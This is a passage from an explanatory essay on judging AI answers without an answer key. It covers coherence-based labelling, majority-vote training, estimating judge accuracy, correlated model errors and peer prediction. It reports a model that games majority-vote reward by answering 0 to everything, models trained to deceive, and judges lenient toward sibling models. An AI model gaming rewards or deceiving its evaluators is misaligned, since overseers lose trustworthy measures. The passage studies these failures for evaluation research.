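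Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise the forecasts together. This improved accuracy by 9.3% and removed 82% to 90% of the consistency violations. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from the evidence in the reasoning. The training also rewarded accuracy on questions that had already resolved, so the model learned from known outcomes as well as from consistency.

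### Internal Coherence Maximization

Developers can also use coherence to create training data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method that starts with a *pretrained* model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training on human demonstrations or ratings. Given a list of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, ICM labels each one true or false without any human labels.

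It scores a whole set of labels at once:

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the other labelled claims)) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, the program hides one claim's label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. If the labels follow an idea the model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness, each one is easier to predict from the others than if the labels were random. But labelling every claim "true" also makes the labels very predictable, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem true.

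Nobody could try every combination of labels for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often as the search goes on.
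5. Repeat, and then train the model on the finished labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. With Wen and colleagues' settings, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points at the start, and about a 2% chance after 1,000 iterations. Step 3 is necessary because the score alone hardly discourages contradictions. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, so a drop in one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the score by almost 6 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only one or two.

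Models trained on ICM's labels were nearly as accurate as models trained on the benchmarks' correct labels. They scored 77.0% against 78.1% at judging maths solutions, and 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues write that they first thought the results too good to be true, so they reran the experiment from a file without the labels, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code.

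*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports that ICM beat training on human labels at judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, by 68.0% to 65.5%. The answer key was a majority vote of four people, while each human training label came from one person. So ICM was better at predicting what most people would say, which is a weaker claim than that it judges helpfulness better than people do.

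In another test, the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The answer key was more independent because the bloggers had stated their own sex. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as training on the correct labels. Five human annotators reached 60%, although their labels contained no contradictions.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of the chatbot Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it matched a version trained on high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another Claude model did the scoring, so the comparison has no independent standard of correctness.

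ICM can bring out only ideas that are already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, then asked for the better poem in each pair. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem pointed to that rule. They also accept that people still have to check whether the model has interpreted an instruction as intended. And they can't rule out that the training data for the Llama models they used included some of the test questions.

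A more worrying case is when another idea is more prominent than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes prompting and probing methods that also try to draw out a model's knowledge without labels on hard tasks. Prominent features unrelated to truth misled all the methods tested. If a model can sort claims more easily by whether they sound confident than by whether they are true, the labels may be highly coherent but track confidence, and nobody would notice without an answer key.

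### Where the outside information comes from

ICM is given no correct labels, so it is surprising that so many of the labels it produces are right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains this through *regularisation*, the standard remedy for a model that fits its examples too closely. A wiggly curve can pass through every point on a graph and still predict the next one badly, so statisticians prefer simpler curves, even if they fit slightly worse.

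Qiu and colleagues measure the simplicity of a set of answers by how many bits it takes to encode them using a pretrained model's predictions. An answer that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The model predicts each answer from the ones before it, so answers that fit together take fewer bits. Coherence is the negative of the total number of bits. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, except that it predicts each answer from all the others.

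They prove that if N of the answers have known correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ:

gap between accuracy on those N and accuracy overall ≤ √((2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 10,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within about 10 points of its accuracy on the labelled part. For a set that takes 500 bits, the limit is about 22 points. So coherence makes a measured accuracy more trustworthy, but measuring accuracy requires correct labels.

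ICM uses no such labels, but Qiu and colleagues argue that the pretrained model has already learned them from its training text. They call the coherence step unsupervised but the whole process, including pretraining, *semi-supervised*, meaning that it combines some correct answers with many unlabelled questions. This also answers the isolation objection to coherentism, because the text connects the model's answers to the world. That connection is only as reliable as the text, so if most of what people have written about a subject is wrong, the most coherent answers will be wrong too.

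Their main theorem supports using a pretrained model as the code, because the best code is the one closest to the process that produces the true answers. They note that this choice maximises only a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases, and that another method could do better on ordinary ones. They conjecture that coherence alone can replace a measured accuracy, and give an informal argument for this.

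One of their examples implies, though they do not say so, that a more coherent guess can score worse when each answer is counted separately, as in most tests. In the example, people choose sauces for burgers and for chips. The chance that somebody has mayonnaise on both is 30%, and the chance of mustard on the burger with ketchup on the chips is 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent guess (1.7 bits against 2.5, where lower is more coherent). But 35% of people put mustard on burgers and 35% put ketchup on chips, while only 30% put mayonnaise on each, so the less coherent guess gets more individual answers right. The more coherent guess is better only if both answers have to be right.

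Qiu and colleagues describe their small experiments as preliminary. With their method, a small model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, so accuracy usually fell after its peak, and a developer with no answer key could not tell when to stop. In early trials, some runs also collapsed into a narrow set of coherent but poor answers. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of each new round from the original model.

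### Consistent and wrong

Developers often use a cruder form of self-agreement to train models. In the version that *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes, the model answers a question 16 times. Each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. In 15 attempts, the majority will be right with probability 0.79, so training that rewards the majority answer will mostly reward the right one, and the model will give it more often. If the model starts at 40%, the majority will be wrong with the same probability, and training will mostly reward the wrong answer. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that 50% is an unstable equilibrium, so any small deviation from it grows. With more than two possible answers,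 the right one can win from a lower starting point if the mistakes are spread across several wrong answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that whichever answer is most probable at the start will approach certainty, whether or not it is right.

Making a model always give its most common answer can raise accuracy and entrench errors at the same time. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of 700 questions. On each of another 300, it is right 20% of the time and otherwise repeats one misconception. Its overall accuracy is 62%. If it always gives its most common answer to each question, its accuracy rises to 70% and it never contradicts itself. But it now gets all 300 of the hard questions wrong every time, and the tester can no longer detect these errors by asking the same question repeatedly.

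Actual training can produce worse failures than this. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and another asked for the top speed of a wheel. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second, but then gave 0 as its final answer to both. Every attempt gave 0, so every attempt earned full reward. The model could safely give this answer to any question, like the forecaster who always answers 0.5.

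*From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a larger model trained on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Agreement among its answers rose much faster when the model was rewarded for matching its majority answer than when it was rewarded for matching the correct one, but accuracy did not rise with it. Rewarding a model's confidence instead has the same problem, since such rewards also reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, as *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) observes.

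Majority voting often works, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why. A model learns from many questions at a time, so wrong rewards matter most when they push it in a common direction. If the mistakes are unrelated, their effects should largely cancel, while the effects of the right rewards add up. The explanation also fits the cases where voting fails because many questions share an error, such as answering 0 to everything or a misconception that affects a whole topic.

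### What a failed check proves and what a passed check is worth

A failed consistency check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but only if the relation between the questions holds. Testers often use a language model to write the paraphrases or negations, and a careless paraphrase can ask a different question. Fluri and colleagues checked theirs by hand and still say they may have missed some errors. Even a sound check doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the tester needs other evidence to find out.

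Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence of accuracy the more often inaccurate systems pass it. Suppose that 95% of accurate forecasters and 60% of inaccurate ones pass a certain check. By Bayes' rule, a failure divides the odds that a forecaster is accurate by 8, but a pass multiplies them by only about 1.6. If developers train every model until it passes, that multiplier falls to 1, and a pass is no longer evidence of accuracy.

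Improvement on one kind of consistency check does not always carry over to others, so testers can guard against misleading results by keeping some checks secret. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its strong violations of the negation check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its violations of the paraphrase check rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who used only the negation check would have reported that the model had become more consistent.

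Even secret consistency checks cannot detect a mistake that affects all the answers in the same way. If a model has the wrong year for a treaty, it can give the wrong age for everyone who signed it, the wrong number of years until the next war, and the wrong anniversary, and all these answers will be consistent with each other.

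## Estimating accuracy from agreement between judges

The fact that two witnesses named Ruth was good evidence of her guilt because we knew how often each was right. A tester usually doesn't know how often her judges are right, whether they are doctors, laboratory tests or language models. But if three judges answer the same questions and make independent errors, she can estimate each judge's accuracy from how often they agree, without an answer key.

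### Three judges and no key

Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to half of them is "yes". Each judge is as accurate when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true answer, whether one judge errs does not depend on whether the others do. Call their accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃.

Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong:

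agreement between 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

This is the formula for a system's score against a faulty key, with the second judge in place of the key. It has two unknowns, so one agreement rate is not enough to solve it. Now let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate minus 1. Multiplying out gives:

c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

The other two pairs have the same kind of equation. If we multiply c₁₂ by c₁₃ and divide by c₂₃, the terms for judges 2 and 3 cancel:

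c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (2a₁ − 1)²

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. For judge 1, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so a₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7.

But 0.64 also has a negative square root. If the judges were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, they would agree at exactly the same rates, because reversing every verdict doesn't change who agrees with whom. Asking more questions won't show which set of accuracies is right. The tester has to assume that her judges do better than chance, which is reasonable for radiologists reading X-rays but less so for people taking a quiz about popular misconceptions.

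Small errors in the agreement rates also produce larger errors in the estimates. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily move the agreement rate between judges 2 and 3 from 62% to 60%, which would raise the estimate for judge 1 from 90% to 94%. If judges 2 and 3 were barely better than guessing, c₂₃ would be close to zero, and dividing by it would make the estimate almost worthless.

The formula works for any proportion of "yes" answers, provided each judge is equally accurate on questions whose answer is "yes" and those whose answer is "no". Suppose three lenient judges mark a set of solutions, half of them correct. Each judge passes every correct solution and independently catches 60% of the wrong ones, so each is 80% accurate. Any two agree 76% of the time, and from this the formula estimates each judge's accuracy as 86%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of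 noisy AI agents*, criticises an earlier published solution for making this mistake by multiplying two judges' overall error rates to find how often both were wrong. The lenient judges each have an error rate of 20%, so this method predicts that two of them will both be wrong on 4% of the solutions. They are both wrong on 8%, because all their errors fall on the incorrect half.

### Clinicians and skin tests

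Judges may be lenient or harsh, so we need a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. On yes-or-no questions, this gives each judge two unknown error rates. The share of questions whose true answer is "yes" is also unknown, so R judges leave 2R + 1 unknowns. Their answers can form 2ᴿ patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so they supply 2ᴿ − 1 separate numbers. Two judges supply three numbers for five unknowns, and three judges supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) therefore gives three judges as the minimum unless the tester adds further assumptions.

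Statisticians call these *latent-class* models because nobody observes the class that each case truly belongs to. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated clinicians' error rates this way. Five anaesthetists had rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and no record showed how fit the patients really were. The method goes round in a loop:

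1. Guess each patient's true category, for example from the majority rating, and express the guess as probabilities.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate how common each category is and how often each doctor mistakes one category for another.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probabilities for each patient, giving more weight to doctors who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

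Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best fit the ratings. The method assumes that every patient really belongs to one category, that a doctor's error rates are the same for all patients in a category, and that the doctors' errors are independent of one another given the patient's true category. It also needs a lot of data, because four categories and five doctors give 63 unknowns. Dawid and Skene checked how stable their estimates were by leaving out doctors and patients.

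Walter and Irwig work through a smaller case in which three radiologists checked the X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickened lung linings. All three found nothing in 1,513 men, and all three found thickening in 34. The model estimates that about 5% of the men had the condition. Radiologists 1 and 3 missed about a quarter of the cases and wrongly reported thickening in 1% of healthy men, while radiologist 2 missed 36% of the cases and wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of healthy men. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points for the share of cases missed.

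With only two judges, a tester can use two groups of cases instead. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that this works if the disease is more common in one group and each test has the same error rates in both. Each group provides three numbers, so the tester has six numbers to solve for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the frequency of the disease in each group.

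They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the older Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 3% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. The sanatorium data came from an earlier study, which also reported both tests' results for 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of those patients and the Tine test 3.3%, which matches the estimates within the margin of error.

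This is good evidence because growing bacteria is very different from measuring a swelling on the arm. But it checks only how many cases the tests missed, since all 362 patients had the disease. Hui and Walter say independence is plausible for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own tests both rely on a skin reaction, so a healthy person with unusually reactive skin might test positive on both.

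A tester could use the same design for a language model by giving two judges the model's answers to a set of easy questions, most of which it gets right, and a set of hard questions, most of which it gets wrong. She would have to assume that the judges spot mistakes equally well in both sets. They probably don't, because questions that are hard for the model are likely to be hard for the judges too.

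### When judges share errors

All these methods treat agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, so they can't distinguish accuracy from copying. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies that are right 70% of the time, and judge 3 is independent and right 90% of the time. The copies always agree, so c₁₂ = 1. Each agrees with judge 3 equally often, so c₁₃ and c₂₃ cancel and (2a₁ − 1)² = 1. The formula therefore gives both copies an accuracy of 100%. It gives judge 3, the most accurate of the three, only 66%, which is how often it agrees with the copies.

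Errors don't have to match completely for this to happen. Walter and Irwig warn that correlated errors usually make judges look too accurate and may make a judge whose errors are independent look unskilled. They say this could explain the radiologists' results. Reader 2 may have been worse than the others, or readers 1 and 3 may have shared mistakes. Three judges provide just enough numbers to calculate the estimates, leaving none to test which explanation is right.

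Hard questions can cause the same problem. In the earlier example of a half-easy test, the system and the key were each 85% accurate and agreed 79% of the time. If three judges agreed with one another that often for the same reason, the formula would estimate their accuracy at 88% instead of the true 85%.

A fourth judge makes it possible to check for some kinds of copying. If all four are independent, then under the simple model:

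c₁₂ × c₃₄ = c₁₃ × c₂₄ = c₁₄ × c₂₃

If judges 1 and 2 share errors but not with the rest, the first product will be larger than the other two. Walter and Irwig describe a more general test of fit that also becomes possible with four judges. This test may miss real correlations, and a bad fit can have other causes.

This kind of check can't find an error that all the judges share equally. Suppose they all learned from a textbook that is right about 80% of the questions, and each independently repeats its answer 90% of the time. Any two agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives each an accuracy of 90%. That is how often each judge repeats the textbook's answer, but their true accuracy is 74%. The three products above are equal, and adding a hundred more judges who learned from the same textbook won't change the estimate.

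A failed assumption sometimes produces an impossible result. For example, if the agreement rates were 95%, 72% and 68%, the formula would give judge 1 an accuracy of 102%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, uses impossible results like this to reject groups of judges whose errors are too closely correlated. He points out that scoring judges against the majority vote never gives such a warning, because the resulting accuracies always look plausible. On three standard datasets, the groups that passed his checks sometimes gave estimates accurate to within about 1%, but even small correlations remained a problem. The perfect copies would also pass, because their estimated accuracy of 100% is possible.

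### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using results for 349 models from one collection and 71 from another. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Two related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. If two models were each wrong a quarter of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6% of questions.

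The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this. If the key is wrong about a question, all the models that answer correctly choose the same option and are marked wrong. Two perfect models would share all their supposed errors. But such mistakes can't explain much of the 22% unless the key was wrong remarkably often.

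Models' errors are still correlated in newer work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. By comparison, a majority vote of 15 judges would be right on 98% of yes-or-no questions if each judge were right 75% of the time and their errors were independent.

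The study concludes that the models collectively "know" the answer because at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since if 15 people guessed at random on a test with four options per question, at least one of them would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors can also bias a judge model towards models like itself. Suppose two models, one unrelated to the judge and one a sibling from the same family, each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge passes all the correct answers and catches 140 of the unrelated model's mistakes, but only 60 of its sibling's, because it tends to make the same errors. It therefore reports an accuracy of 86% for the unrelated model and 94% for its sibling, although both are 80% accurate. The judge may also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own, whether or not the content is right.

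The measurements above are reason to expect this bias, but they compare models' answers, not the marks that models give one another. To measure the bias directly, a tester could collect wrong answers from two families of models, have people verify that they are wrong, and give them all to a judge from each family. If each judge passes more of its own family's mistakes, a difference in leniency between the judges can't explain the result.

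Researchers often skip even the simpler check of comparing an automated judge with human judgement. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed papers on measuring how uncertain language models are, and found that only 14 of the 61 that used an automated judge had made this comparison. They also ranked seven measures of a model's confidence, first with human markers and then with automated ones. Bad judges often placed the best measure between fourth and sixth. A judge's overall quality only roughly predicted how much it distorted the ranking, because the distortion also depended on whether its mistakes fell on answers given with high or low confidence. So a judge's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether it will identify the best measure.

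### Which error rates are possible

A tester can work out which accuracies are logically consistent with the judges' verdicts without assuming that the judges are independent. Corrada-Emmanuel argues in *The logic of NTQR evaluations* that this avoids an endless chain of examiners who must themselves be examined, because the method relies only on arithmetic, which applies to every test.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* works through a test in which a judge sorts ten items into two groups, such as correct and incorrect solutions. Before the judge's verdicts are known, there are 286 possible combinations of three numbers: how many solutions are correct, how many of those the judge passes, and how many incorrect solutions it fails. Suppose the judge passes four solutions and fails six. It can't have rightly passed more than four or rightly failed more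 than six, which leaves 210 combinations. The three numbers must also be consistent with exactly four passes and six fails. For example, if seven solutions are correct and the judge rightly failed only one, then it wrongly failed five, so it must have rightly passed two. This requirement leaves 35 combinations.

Those 35 still include a perfect score and a score of zero, so one judge's totals put no limit on its overall accuracy. The totals become useful with two judges, because both must be marked against the same answer key.

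The tester chooses a minimum accuracy for every judge on every kind of answer. She then goes through each possible mix of correct answers in the answer key. If no mix would let all the judges meet the minimum, the test raises an alarm. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) applied this approach to three language models that had graded another model's arithmetic.

The 2025 paper's main example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a test in which judges choose the better of two chatbot replies or call a tie. A panel of the test's creators chose the first reply 5 times, chose the second 10 times and called a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose the first 4 times, chose the second 18 times and called a tie 3 times. The 25 correct answers could be split among the three options in 351 ways.

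According to the paper, the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46%, but the paper's counts seem to put the limit at 67%. If the correct answers were 6 firsts, 15 seconds and 4 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3 of them, and the panel on 5, 10 and 4. Both judges would then be right at least two thirds of the time on every kind of answer, and no other division of the correct answers gives a higher minimum. Either limit is well above GPT-4's accuracy on ties, which was about 14% when measured against human experts' verdicts.

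If a correct answer key exists, an alarm proves that at least one judge has fallen short, but it doesn't identify which one. Someone still has to examine the disputed items, perhaps by asking one judge to show where the other went wrong. As *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) acknowledges, judges who agree could all be perfect, however unlikely that is. The alarm therefore doesn't go off for the two copies or the textbook's readers. It works best for judges who differ a lot and seldom goes off for models that share most of their errors.

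### Peer prediction

A judge may also know the right answer but give a different one, for instance because it was trained to please. *Peer prediction* gives judges a reason to be honest by rewarding answers that help predict what other judges will say. Economists developed it for surveys and paid online work, where nobody can check the answers.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer a question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates how probable one model's answer is, reads a second model's answer, and estimates again. The second model earns:

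score = log P(first answer, given the second answer) − log P(first answer)

If the expert's estimate rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the score is one bit, using base-2 logarithms. Each model's total combines its scores from predicting all the others.

An expert who knew how often the three independent judges agree would give them average total scores of about 0.25, 0.22 and 0.12 bits per question, which correctly ranks them by their accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. With only two judges, both would score the same for predicting each other, because each judge's answers give the same amount of information about the other's. So ranking judges by these scores takes at least three judges, as estimating their accuracies did.

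The method's main theorem is that honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest while the others are honest, and that no other equilibrium rewards anyone more. The theorem assumes that participants and experts all start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for models trained on different data. They prove that honesty is still nearly an equilibrium if there are many participants and experts and their starting beliefs come from the same population.

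They tested the method on about 37,000 questions from 85 fields, using the answer keys only to measure the results. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost, although the expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. Training on scores from an ordinary judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

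They also compared how well judge models and peer prediction could tell honest models from models instructed to deceive. Judge models did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold, and it improved as the gap grew. This is promising for testers who need to check models more capable than any judge they trust. But in the training experiment, only one of the four participants was instructed to deceive, so most of an honest participant's peers were also honest.

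Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If every model answers "yes" to everything, the expert is already certain of each answer, so reading another answer can't improve its prediction. Every model scores zero, and a model that starts answering honestly on its own still scores zero. Models score lower in this *uninformative equilibrium* than in the honest one, which is an improvement on majority-vote training, where the model that answered 0 to every question earned full reward. But if a whole group of models has already drifted into giving one answer, no single model can raise its score by changing its answers.

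Another equilibrium gives the models the same reward as honesty. If every model swaps "yes" and "no" and the expert accounts for this, the answers predict one another just as well as before. This corresponds to the second solution of the three-judge formula. It is less of a worry here because the expert is a language model that interprets "yes" in its ordinary sense.

Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose the participants are the two copies that are right 70% of the time and the independent judge that is right 90% of the time. Each copy predicts the other perfectly and scores about 1.08 bits per question in total, while the better judge scores 0.15. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and they leave collusion to further research. Two versions of the same model could get this advantage without colluding, by making the same mistakes.

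## Success in practice as a test of reasoning

Two copies of a model may both approve a faulty bridge design, but the bridge can still collapse. Acting on an answer can therefore expose an error that every available judge shares. From the 1870s, the American pragmatists built theories of truth and knowledge around the practical consequences of beliefs. They disagreed about what success in practice shows, and each answered the regress of justification differently.

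### Peirce, James, Dewey and Rescher

Charles Sanders Peirce, a scientist and logician, described inquiry in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) as a struggle to get from doubt to belief. People can settle their beliefs by stubbornness, by obeying an authority or by following whatever seems agreeable to reason. Peirce preferred the method of science because it lets us correct our beliefs against something outside our thinking. A year later, he defined truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate".

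Peirce answers the regress by arguing that inquiry starts from beliefs nobody actually doubts, and that doubting one of them takes a reason, just as believing does. These beliefs aren't foundations, because later experience can overturn any of them. Someone who thinks 80% of the beans in a sack are white, when only half are, will discover her error if she keeps drawing beans at random. But she can't learn from Peirce's account how close her estimate is after ten draws, and a hospital that must choose an AI model by Monday has the same problem.

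William James put more weight on what a belief does for the person who holds it. In *Pragmatism* (1907), a man lost in the woods sees what looks like a cow path, pictures a house at the end of it, follows it and saves himself. For James, an idea becomes true by leading us well in this way. He compared most of our beliefs to banknotes, which pass from hand to hand as long as nobody refuses them. But somebody must have checked them against experience, just as paper money once needed cash behind it. The chain of justification therefore ends in an experience instead of another argument. If lawyers mark an exam and other lawyers vouch for them, James would ask whether any of them had seen a contract hold up in court.

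In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), John Dewey used the term *warranted assertibility* in place of *knowledge*. A claim has warrant when a competent inquiry has resolved the doubt that prompted the inquiry, though later inquiry can lead to the warrant being withdrawn. One of his examples is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. People find out where the fire and the exits are, form a plan and test it by acting. They rely on the position of the exits without first proving that their eyes are reliable, because nothing has given them reason to doubt it. Justification is needed only where there is real doubt, so no regress of justifications starts.

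In *Methodological Pragmatism* (1977), Nicholas Rescher used practical success to test methods rather than individual beliefs, as pragmatists had often done, because a single false belief can succeed by luck. A method justifies the beliefs it produces, and the success of acting on those beliefs, over many cases and many users, justifies the method. This directly answers the sceptics' wheel. Roxanne reasoned in a circle because she used the fuel gauge to check itself. If she runs out of petrol while it reads "full", she has evidence from outside the gauge that it is wrong. Rescher admitted that some circularity remains, since we need a method to tell whether an action succeeded and to infer that what worked before will work again. He thought this circularity harmless as long as practical failure could still overturn the whole arrangement.

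### When success misleads

False theories can succeed. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while wrongly treating heat as a fluid. Peirce can reply that scientists eventually found the mistake. Dewey can say that the fluid theory once had warrant and then lost it, but this doesn't settle whether the theory was true. James's position is harder to defend, because he must either call the theory true for as long as it worked or say that it never worked well enough, and it is hard to see how anyone in 1824 could have known that.

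Practical success tests a method only for mistakes that cause noticeable harm. This weakens Rescher's reply that a general method could hardly keep succeeding if most of its results were false. Suppose that 10% of the mushrooms in a forest are poisonous, and a cautious guidebook lists as poisonous all of those and another 80% that are edible. The guidebook is wrong about 80% of the mushrooms, yet nobody who follows it dies.

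Judging reasoning by its success also requires a criterion for success. Bertrand Russell objected to James that it is easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing it has good effects on the whole. This problem matters much more for a prison sentence, where people disagree about what the sentence should achieve, than for a bridge, since hardly anyone disputes that bridges should stay up.

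Failures may also go unseen. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a worthless remedy, and 50 of them recover on their own. Of the other 50, 40 go to another doctor. She sees the remaining 60 patients again, finds 50 of them well, and concludes that the remedy works 83% of the time.

### Copying what works

Scientists who copy successful colleagues can make such mistakes harder to notice. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) simulated communities of 20 to 200 scientists exploring an artificial world. The variables follow regular patterns in parts of this world, and the rest is noise. Each scientist takes measurements and fits a small neural network to them as her theory. Scientists also swap data, and those whose theories fit badly tend to copy parts of other scientists' theories. A setting called success bias controls how strongly they favor copying theories that seem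 to fit best. Because Louis and Dubova built the world, they could compare how good a theory looked to the scientists with how well it predicted new measurements.

In 2,301 simulations, theories generally looked better than they were, and the gap widened as the world became more complex. The gap appeared even when nobody copied anybody, but strong success bias made it larger. Success bias improved the worst theories (correlation 0.36) and harmed the best ones (correlation −0.57). Scientists who study the same part of the world end up making similar predictions, which leaves fewer different ideas that could lead to a better theory.

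Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the social settings that made theories *look* most successful. In all six worlds they tried, it moved towards strong success bias and the most flexible theories. The settings it reached near the end of the search ranked at the 81st percentile of randomly chosen settings for apparent success, but at the 32nd for actual success.

The simulated scientists judge a theory on the same data they used to fit it, so a flexible theory can score well by memorising noise. Real scientists can keep some data back, which should narrow the gap between apparent and actual success. The paper also describes apparent success as an average error and actual success as an average percentage error, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, although the percentile rankings don't depend on that size. Louis and Dubova say the results may have little application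 to real science, but AI developers share a risk that the paper describes. If every developer copies the training method with the best score on a popular test, a method that benefits from faults in the test may spread fastest.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts come closest to what a pragmatist would want, because the event either happens or it doesn't, and no judge has to decide whether the reasoning was good. The usual measure is again the Brier score:

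Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a model gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and their average, the Brier score, is 0.125. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

Exaggerating doesn't help. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

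p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. The term p(1 − p) depends on the questions. Someone who correctly assigns a probability of 2% to each of a series of unlikely events can expect a score of about 0.02, while the best possible forecaster of coin tosses can expect 0.25. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

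Telling good forecasters apart also takes many questions. Suppose the right probability is always 0.7, and one forecaster says 0.7 while another says 0.8. If forecasts are scored by squared error, the first forecaster's score is better by only 0.01 on average, but on any single question it is either 0.15 better or 0.05 worse. She would need about 340 independent questions before her expected lead was twice its standard error.

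### Where AI forecasters stand

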